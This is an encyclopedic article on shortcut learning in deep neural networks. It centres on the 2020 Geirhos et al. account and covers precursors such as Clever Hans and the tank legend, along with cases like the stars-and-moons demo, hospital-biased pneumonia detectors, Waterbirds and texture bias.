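# Shortcut learning in deep neural networks: the 2020 account by Geirhos and colleagues and its use in later surveys of language models

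## The problem and its earlier names

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on the usual test but differs from the rule its makers wanted. In the standard example, an image classifier, a program that assigns a category to a photograph, may label cows correctly in pastures but miss a cow on a beach. It may also report grazing animals on an empty green hillside.

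A person who can recognise cows in pasture photographs can also recognise one by the sea. A system that succeeds only on the pasture photographs has probably learned to rely on the grass. Grass is nearly as good a guide to the label as the animal is when the test photographs come from the same sort of collection as the training photographs, so a high score on that test doesn't show whether the system relies on the grass or the animal. In *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered failures of this kind from several fields and argued that they have one form. Their account has a long prehistory, much of it outside computing.

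### Training and testing

A classifier learns from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with the correct label y, such as "cow". The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns x into a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. An optimiser changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training examples. The loss does not measure how the model arrived at the label, so if a green background lowers it as much as the animal's outline does, the loss alone does not favour the outline.

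A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output, such as an outline, a patch of texture, a single pixel, or the presence of a word. Engineers once wrote features by hand, but a deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple computations, forms its own during training. Much of the method's strength comes from this, but it also means that designers may be wrong about what a network has learned.

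Researchers usually split their data at random and keep part of it as a test set. Training and test examples then come independently from one probability distribution, P(x, y), so the test is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Such a test detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that identifies cows by the grass around them, because grass appears in the same proportion of the test photographs. Detecting the second kind of model requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, with examples from a systematically different distribution, such as cows on sand or horses on grass. The 2020 paper sorts decision rules by which of these tests they pass.

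Most of the vision experiments behind the account used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The usual training set was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

A pretrained language model first learns from a large body of text without task labels, by predicting missing words or the next word. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task and changes the model's weights. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user writes a few solved examples and a new case into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Misleading regularities can occur in the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, or the examples in a prompt.

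Much of the language research concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the premise "Two children are kicking a ball in the park", the hypothesis "The children are asleep" is a contradiction, "The children are moving" is an entailment, and "The children are cousins" is neutral because the premise leaves this open. The intended solution is to compare the two sentences. A model that gets the label from the hypothesis alone is using a shortcut, even if it scores well.

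### Animals and students

The best-documented precursor to the idea of shortcut learning is the case of Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. Hans seemed to count, add, read and keep track of the calendar, and gave his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did.

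Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when the questioner knew the number on a card, the horse Hans tapped it correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials. When nobody knew the number, he was correct in 8 per cent of 49 trials. In the addition tests, two men each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that only he could know the sum, and he got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters knew the sum, he got 29 of 31 right.

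Tests with blinders showed that the horse Hans relied on sight. He was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. Questioners unknowingly signalled the answer by jerking their heads slightly upward when his taps reached the right number. Hans had been getting bread and carrots for correct answers, so watching the questioner's head brought him the same reward as doing arithmetic would have.

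Each exhibition was an i.i.d. test. The questioner knew the answer and stood in view every time, so further successes would not have strengthened the evidence that Hans could do arithmetic. Pfungst's report also shows how a test can mislead when it removes only part of the cue. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, the observers could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72 per cent of those 39 correctly. A Berlin newspaper reported that the horse still responded correctly with blinders on.

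Geirhos and colleagues begin their own history of the problem with rats, though the evidence for this example is much thinner. The rats learned their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because the rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Comparative psychologists, who study mental abilities across species, call this unintended cue learning.

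The paper's source for the maze episode is a private communication from Nicholas Rawlins, in whose Oxford laboratory it took place, rather than a published experiment. Felix Wichmann, a co-author of the paper, heard about it in the early 1990s and confirmed it with Rawlins by email in November 2019. Rawlins was in a position to know, but the paper gives no number of rats or error rates, so outsiders have nothing to check. *Sometimes too convenient*, an account of the paper for the general public by the research network Cyber Valley, presents the episode as an ordinary experiment.

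In the invented example from education, Alice spends weeks absorbed in the world of Hannibal, while Bob memorises dates and numbers the night before the exam. They have to choose whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, and Bob does better. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning and contrast it with deep learning, by which they mean studying for understanding, not training a network with many layers.

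Some evidence supports the story. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, compared a multiple-choice examination with an assignment essay. Students who used deep strategies tended to do worse in the multiple-choice examination, while those who used surface strategies tended to write poorer essays. These are associations, and it is less clear whether the form of an exam changes how people study. When 248 Australian psychology and business students filled in a questionnaire with a hypothetical exam in mind, their answers did not differ significantly between multiple-choice and essay exams, though they did differ significantly by discipline. The analogy with machine learning needs only the weaker point that an exam can favour a strategy its setters did not want.

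### Tanks, dataset bias and covariate shift

In a computing folk tale, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in 1992, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network did well even on photographs it had not seen in training, but failed completely on a new set from the same woods. Someone finally noticed that the network had learned to detect shadows, because the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day.

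The tank experiment probably never happened. Gwern Branwen's web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, begun in 2011 and expanded since, collects the retellings and traces their origins. They differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had detected clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment.

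Branwen suggests that the tank legend may have begun with a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, around 1963, about a network that detected tanks in pictures. Fredkin objected that the tank picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen thinks the speaker was describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in those years. Kanal remembered that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The group's preliminary studies also used a processing step that removed absolute brightness, which would have prevented the error in the legend.

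Geirhos and colleagues mention "the tank legend" only as one of the older names for their subject, citing Branwen's essay. Branwen is more sceptical than they are about the danger itself, arguing that dataset bias is real, but that if it regularly made deployed systems useless, people would have plenty of true stories to tell and would not need this one. The 2020 paper can be read as a partial reply, since it describes published cases, including a pneumonia detector that did badly on X-rays from hospitals it had not seen. These cases show that the failure occurs, but they are a selection and do not show how often.

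Even stories with a traceable source can change as people retell them. In one popular example, a network distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Branwen found that Ribeiro and colleagues, who described it in 2016, had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the fault.

Dataset bias is better documented. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier could guess, at better than chance, which of several image collections a photograph came from, which would be impossible if each collection were a fair sample of the visible world. They also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. In Branwen's summary, a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57 to 36 per cent accuracy on the cars in PASCAL, a rival collection. The models were support vector machines, an older method than deep networks. Branwen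 points out that performance never fell to near zero in any pairing, so a classifier can rely partly on shortcuts specific to its collection while also learning something about cars.

Statisticians already used the term "covariate shift" for one way in which training and test data can differ. The distribution of examples factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is the probability of an input and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given that input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and use while P(y | x) stays the same. Photographs of cows on beaches are an example, because they were rare in training but their correct label is still "cow". The term describes only the data, and a model that recognizes cows by their shape labels these photographs correctly despite the same shift. Explaining why one model fails and another does not also requires knowing which rule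 each model learned, which the shortcut account mainly concerns.

### The 2020 paper

The seven authors worked in Tübingen and Toronto. Robert Geirhos (then a doctoral student), Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Claudio Michaelis contributed equally. Richard Zemel, Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and Felix Wichmann jointly supervised the work. They posted a preprint in April 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article online on 10 November.

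"Shortcut learning in deep neural networks" is a Perspective, the journal's label for an article that argues for a way of seeing existing work. Its one experiment is a toy demonstration with images of stars and moons. The rest of its evidence comes from other studies, some by the same authors, so the strength of the account depends on the strength of those studies.

The preprint and journal versions differ slightly, which matters to anyone who quotes them. In the preprint, the authors acknowledged that their examples lean towards computer vision. The main text of the journal version omits that sentence, although its examples still lean the same way, and the discussion of other areas, such as language and reinforcement learning, has moved to a supplement. The journal version also adds a fifth recommendation to the preprint's four, which is to ask whether anyone should be solving a task before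 asking whether a network can solve it.

The central claim of Geirhos and colleagues is that many seemingly unrelated failures of deep networks have the same form. In each case, the network has learned a decision rule that does well on data like its training data but is not the rule its designers intended. The network fails when the data change so that the two rules give different answers, although the intended rule would still have worked.

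Geirhos and colleagues said they aimed to bring together existing work that separate communities had been doing under different names. They also wanted out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests to replace independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) ones as the normal way of judging a model. Geirhos told Cyber Valley that a shortcut is only the most convenient option for an algorithm, and that a suitably challenging task can get it to learn highly complex relationships. The 2020 article makes the stronger claim that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem", so what they learn depends on what makes a solution easy.

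## The four kinds of decision rule in the 2020 account

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by elimination. They start with all possible decision rules, where a rule is anything that assigns an output to every input, and remove those that fail on the training data. They then remove the rules that fit the training data but fail an i.i.d. test. The remaining rules include the shortcuts and the intended solution, and only the intended solution also passes an o.o.d. test.

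The paper classifies features by whether they work on the training images, on new images from the same distribution (the i.i.d. test), and on images from a different distribution (the o.o.d. test). Its example is telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. A rule that labels an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel uses an uninformative feature. Both shapes are white, so the rule fails even on the training images. A rule that stores the training images with their labels and guesses on everything else uses overfitting features, which work in training but fail the i.i.d. test. Shortcut features work in training and on the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test. Intended features, here the object's shape, work in training and on both tests.

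Which of these names a feature gets depends on the task and its data. The presence of white pixels is uninformative here, but their number is a shortcut feature because the stars are larger than the moons. Location would be the intended feature if the task were to say which corner an object is in. The scheme also assumes that somebody has settled what the intended solution is, an assumption that later authors dispute.

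### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues made 4,000 training images of 200 × 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. They put the stars at random places in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. After five passes through the data, it classified all the training images correctly. On 2,000 test images with the shapes placed anywhere in the image, it got 51.0 per cent right, which is close to chance.

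At least three rules solve the training images. The table gives the result of applying each one consistently.

| Rule | i.i.d. test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the object | Right | About half right | Right |
| Number of white pixels | Right | Right | Fails |
| Shape of the object | Right | Right | Right |

Geirhos and colleagues ran the test with random positions, while the entries for random sizes follow from the rules. The network's score of 51.0 per cent with random positions suggests that it relied on location, since a network that counted white pixels or recognised shapes would still have classified the objects correctly. A test with random sizes alone would not have revealed this shortcut.

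People would find the location rule awkward, but it is easy for a network with fully connected layers. An object is a star exactly when it is in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas. Half the stars and half the moons are in the upper half, and half of each are in the left half, so neither the row nor the column is enough alone. But fully connected layers can learn a separate weight for each location, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. The whole rule is then one weighted sum of the pixels, with positive weights in the two star quarters and negative weights in the other two.

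In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from using the location rule. Their convolutional network ended with global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses across the image and so seems to discard where they occurred. It scored 100 per cent both in training and when positions were randomised. This rules out the location rule, but the white-pixel rule would also pass the randomised test, so the experiment does not establish that the network learned shape.

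The footnote is also too strong as a general claim. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that convolutional networks can learn location from the borders of the image, where part of a filter falls outside the image. They trained networks to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, with one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. A network with the usual border of zeros scored 99.8 per cent when the test images kept this arrangement and 8.4 per cent when they swapped it. A score so far below 50 per cent means the network mostly followed position. With a border wide enough for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel, the network scored 89.7 per cent on both tests.

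Pooling does not necessarily remove location either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in the cells of a grid and trained convolutional networks to identify the cell. Although the networks ended in global average pooling, they were right every time on grids of up to 7 × 7, because different filters responded to different places. Elsewhere in the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues say only that convolutions make location harder to use, and this weaker claim fits the later evidence.

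### Why an i.i.d. test cannot separate the rules

The location, white-pixel and shape rules give the same label to every image that the stars-and-moons training distribution can produce, so a larger i.i.d. test set could not distinguish between them.

More generally, if two rules disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs in a distribution, their expected accuracies on an i.i.d. test differ by at most ε. A test of n examples includes at least one input on which they disagree with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For stars and moons ε is zero, but in collections of photographs it is more likely to be small but above zero. If one cow in 1,000 stands on sand, a test with 1,000 cows has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such picture, but misclassifying one would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

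The problem also arises with data other than images. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with networks of points. The intended rule is to check whether two points lie on the same ring, exactly half its length apart. In the training examples, simply checking whether the two points are connected always gives the same answer. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the 2020 paper written by three of its authors, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape to location when both solve the training task. The data provide no such reason, but the choice of architecture can.

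D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much models with similar i.i.d. scores can differ on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, which controls the random parts of training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on the usual test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

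D'Amour and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the intended rule scores worse than the shortcut on the i.i.d. test. The four nested sets do not represent this case well, because a strict pass mark at the i.i.d. step would remove the intended rule and keep the shortcut. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out a simple version with two possible labels and two signals. The intended signal matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 in all data, and the shortcut signal matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ depends on the source of the data. When the training value of ρ is greater than γ, the shortcut rule is more accurate in training, and Li proves that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, follows the shortcut if large weights are penalized.

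In one of Li's settings, γ is 0.55 and ρ is 0.80 in training, so the intended rule is right 77.5 per cent of the time and the shortcut 90 per cent. If ρ falls to 0.70 in a new source, the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time and still beats the intended rule. If ρ falls to −0.30, the shortcut is right only 35 per cent of the time. The learned rule is the same in both new sources, so a model can pass an out-of-distribution test while relying on a shortcut.

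Something similar happens with real test sets. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions answered in accompanying passages. They ranked the models by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, then compared that ranking with the models' rankings by score on SQuAD's own i.i.d. test and on several other question collections. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The i.i.d. test gave a τ of 0.70, while two of the supposedly harder o.o.d. collections, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, gave 0.25 and 0.09.

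One reason is that the collections share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found that a model trained on SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts for its accuracy about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. The fourth step of the taxonomy therefore needs o.o.d. tests in which the particular shortcut fails, not just data from a different source.

### How overfitting differs

An i.i.d. test reveals overfitting but not a shortcut such as the location rule, because that rule holds for every new image from the training distribution. In practice, one model can both overfit and take a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) used an artificial cow-and-camel task in which the background matched the animal in 90 per cent of the training examples. The animal reliably predicted the label, but they scaled the background feature so that the model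 would learn it faster. The model relied on the background at first, then learned to use the animal because it had misclassified the exceptions. It ended up classifying new examples correctly.

When Bayat and colleagues added random details unique to each example, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. With every training label right, it had no further pressure to learn the animal, so it classified new examples by background. Such a model would score about 90 per cent on an i.i.d. test, a drop from 100 per cent in training that looks like mild overfitting. On data where the background is unrelated to the animal, it would be right only half the time.

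Bayat and colleagues argue that spurious correlations, links between a feature and the label that a model is not supposed to use, are so harmful because they combine with memorisation. Their argument applies to data that contain exceptions to the correlation. The stars-and-moons images contained none, and the fully connected network took the shortcut without having anything to memorise.

### An opportunity and a way of taking it

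Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to shortcut opportunities and feature combination. A shortcut opportunity is a regularity in the data that allows an unintended solution. Many opportunities come from real relationships, such as cows usually standing on grass, so collecting more photographs in the same way will not remove them. Feature combination is how the model puts features together into a decision rule, including which ones it ignores.

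The second part matters because most classifiers learn discriminatively. Training rewards them for using any feature that separates the labels in the dataset, so they need not represent what a typical star or moon looks like. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on a single telltale pixel. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with blocking in animal learning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well. A good object recogniser should ignore some evidence, such as where the object is in the picture, but ignoring the features that define the category is a fault.

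The stars-and-moons experiment supports the division into two parts. The location shortcut was available to both networks in the same 4,000 images, but only the fully connected one used it. Scattering the shapes over the whole canvas in training would have removed the shortcut for both.

In Li's model, a classifier can use a shortcut feature without following a shortcut rule. Even when the intended signal is always right, logistic regression gives some weight to a shortcut signal that usually agrees with the label. But it gives more weight to the intended signal, so the intended signal decides every case where the two conflict. The classifier therefore makes no errors, even on data where the shortcut is usually wrong.

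How much a model uses a shortcut opportunity can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human judgements. The researchers then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to one about a man or one about a woman. The correlation between these leanings and the share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. All the models had the same training data, so the opportunity alone cannot explain the difference.

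### Generalisation in an unintended direction

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network that fails an o.o.d. test has still generalised, but in a direction that its designers did not intend. The location rule, for example, extends to new images, and a network that followed it strictly would also label a square in the top right corner "star".

Geirhos and colleagues' main example is a set of abstract patterns that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. The patterns come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). A program modelled on evolution changed images at random and kept those that a network trained on ImageNet scored higher for some category. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 88 per cent, about the same as for natural photographs, though people could not recognise the objects.

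Many of the images contained some feature of their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needed only features that distinguish its category from others, not everything typical of it. When they evolved images pixel by pixel, the results looked like television static, and the network's median confidence reached only 22 per cent. Its confidence therefore varied between kinds of strange picture, which supports the view that it had learned parts or patterns of guitars and extended them to images without a guitar. Because the researchers searched for images that would fool the network, the result does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

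The same network may fail to recognise an object after a rotation or a little added noise that would not trouble a person. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the same fault, because a model that relies on some features is insensitive to others. The model generalises to new data only if the features it relies on are still present.

A test can be designed to distinguish unintended generalisation from plain failure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. In training, each task tends to occur with a particular irrelevant visual cue, and the o.o.d. test pairs the cues with different tasks. The "shortcut rate" is the percentage of these test episodes in which the robot attempts the task associated with the cue in training instead of the instructed one. Attempting the right task but dropping the object is also a failure,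 but it does not count towards the shortcut rate.

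## Backgrounds, hospital marks and textures in image recognition

The stars-and-moons images were designed to contain a shortcut. With wildlife photographs or hospital X-rays, researchers have to find the unintended regularities and work out whether a network uses them. The best-known examples in the 2020 paper come from networks trained on real images like these. The cow on the beach and the pneumonia detector illustrate shortcut opportunities, and a cat with an elephant's skin illustrates feature combination. For all three, the original studies support a narrower claim than the one people usually repeat.

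### Animals in new places

Geirhos and colleagues take the example of the cow on the beach from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery and colleagues. Beery's team used the cows only as an illustration, running a few photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. Their experiment used pictures of wild animals from twenty camera traps. A camera trap takes pictures automatically from a fixed spot, so the background hardly changes, and a network can learn to associate that background with the animals that often appear there.

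The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from some of the cameras. It mislabelled 19 per cent of new pictures from the same places and 41 per cent of pictures from places it had not seen. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8 per cent at the familiar places and 20 per cent at the new ones. Cropping removes most of the background, but the error was still two and a half times as high at new places as at familiar ones, so a background shortcut probably explains only part of the gap. Lighting, viewing angle and the mix of species can also differ from place to place.

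Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, write that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the backgrounds change and because the region has species that were missing from the training data. The second problem is not a case of shortcut learning, since even a model that ignored the background could not identify a species it was never trained on. To address both problems, they use a general detector to find the animal, then a classifier trained on a smaller set of local pictures to identify the species.

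### Pneumonia and the hospital

The X-ray study has a stronger design because the researchers changed the suspected shortcut and measured the effect. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

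They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A convolutional network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network scored 0.931 on the combined images but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, and Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases but only 20 per cent of the other X-rays. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of how the lungs looked, would give an AUC of 0.861.

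Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit such differences using five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospital systems. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, but the share of cases from each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
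| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same hospitals, but it did no better on those from Indiana. Its performance may also have got worse there, but this is less certain, because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most uneven one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

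The 2020 paper's summary of this study is inaccurate in two ways. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model had unexpectedly learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token, but Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether the images contained enough information to identify the hospital. That network was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6 per cent of the Indiana ones. The token, which technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, strongly influenced the network, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

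Geirhos and colleagues also say that the model could predict pneumonia reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That is true of the calculation that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone, but the network still reached 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where every image came from the same hospital. It also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), though the comparison is rough because there were so few cases.

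Even the figure for Mount Sinai may partly reflect a shortcut. A network distinguished emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. The labels probably contributed too, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

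Some cues of this kind may work in every hospital. Chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition, so a network could detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung and miss untreated patients. The network might still pass a test at a new hospital, so a definition of shortcuts that relies on out-of-distribution failure might not cover this case.

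Similar problems arose with COVID-19 detectors. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, an Italian study from 2021, notes that most published detectors took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could score well by telling adults from children. The Italian researchers gave this as a reason to distrust the published scores but did not measure the effect. Their own test had a milder form of the weakness because its images, though taken later than the training images, came from the same region.

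### Waterbirds

One camera trap or hospital differs from another in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate a single cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, avoided this problem by making Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled the background. They took birds from one collection of photographs and placed them on land or water scenes from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

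A ResNet-50 with standard training labelled every training image correctly and averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on the test set. But Sagawa and colleagues also scored the four combinations of bird and background separately, and the model's accuracy on the worst one was only 60.0 per cent. This measure, called worst-group accuracy, became the usual way to report results on the dataset.

The network had evidently memorised some of the exceptions in training, much as in the later cow-and-camel experiment by Bayat and colleagues. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training before the network could memorise them, average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 per cent, so the network nearly always followed the background in that group. Training that prioritises the worst-off group has raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4 per cent, according to the comparison in *Group-robust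 Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025).

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the bird task to distinguish two sources of shortcut opportunities. Some links exist in nature, such as those between waterbirds and water or cows and grass. Others exist only because of how the data were collected. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, for example, better sampling could remove the link between the signature and waterbirds. Much of the X-ray shortcut is of this second kind, because the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia depended on which collections the researchers pooled and how they labelled them.

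Researchers still use the 2019 Waterbirds test, but a model can do well on it without recognising waterbirds in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the backgrounds but changed the mix of species within the rare group. Worst-group accuracy then fell substantially for most existing methods of reducing background reliance, and by about 35 per cent for one of the best on the original data. The paper also reports results with corrected labels, because some of the original labels were wrong.

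### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

In all these cases the shortcut lay outside the object that the model was supposed to recognise. A network can also use features of the object itself, but only some of those that define it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images from small details alone.

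They modified a ResNet-50 to process 224 × 224 pixel images only in small square patches. Their network, BagNet, calculates how strongly each patch supports each of the 1,000 categories, averages the results over all the patches, and picks the categories with the most support. It has no information about where the patches were, so cutting up a picture of a bicycle and scattering the wheels would make little difference.

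Top-5 accuracy, the usual measure here, counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses. BagNet scored 87.6 per cent with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image's area, and 80.5 per cent with patches of 17 × 17. The lower score is about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9 per cent. A model can therefore classify most ImageNet pictures without knowing how the parts of an object fit together, which makes the dataset a large shortcut opportunity.

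Brendel and Bethge could also see which image patches most influenced BagNet's classifications. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. But most of the evidence came from the objects themselves, including animals' eyes and legs, and the forest behind a deer had little influence.

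Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like this. They scrambled images with a program that preserves local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 90.1 per cent on the normal images and 79.4 per cent on the scrambled ones, which people found very hard to recognise. The program doesn't work with ResNets, so the researchers could not repeat the test on them. In another test, they covered parts of an image separately and then together. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart contributed almost independently to the output, as in BagNet. Such parts interacted more in the deeper and more accurate networks of the time, which therefore resembled BagNet less.

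### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to create images whose shape and texture matched different objects. A standard ResNet-50 gave a picture of a cat with elephant skin a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant.

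The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, evenly divided among 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They combined these objects and textures into 1,280 images, 1,200 of which mixed two different categories. They used only pictures that all four of the networks they tested could classify, so a network could in principle recognise both the object and the texture in each combined image. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

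Geirhos and colleagues scored the answers as follows:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. If a network gives the shape category for 10 images, the texture category for 30 and something else for 60, its shape bias is 25 per cent, although it recognised the shape in only a tenth of the images. This exclusion matters because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

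People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks scored 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 (VGG-16). Another ten people still often chose the shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and choose the texture.

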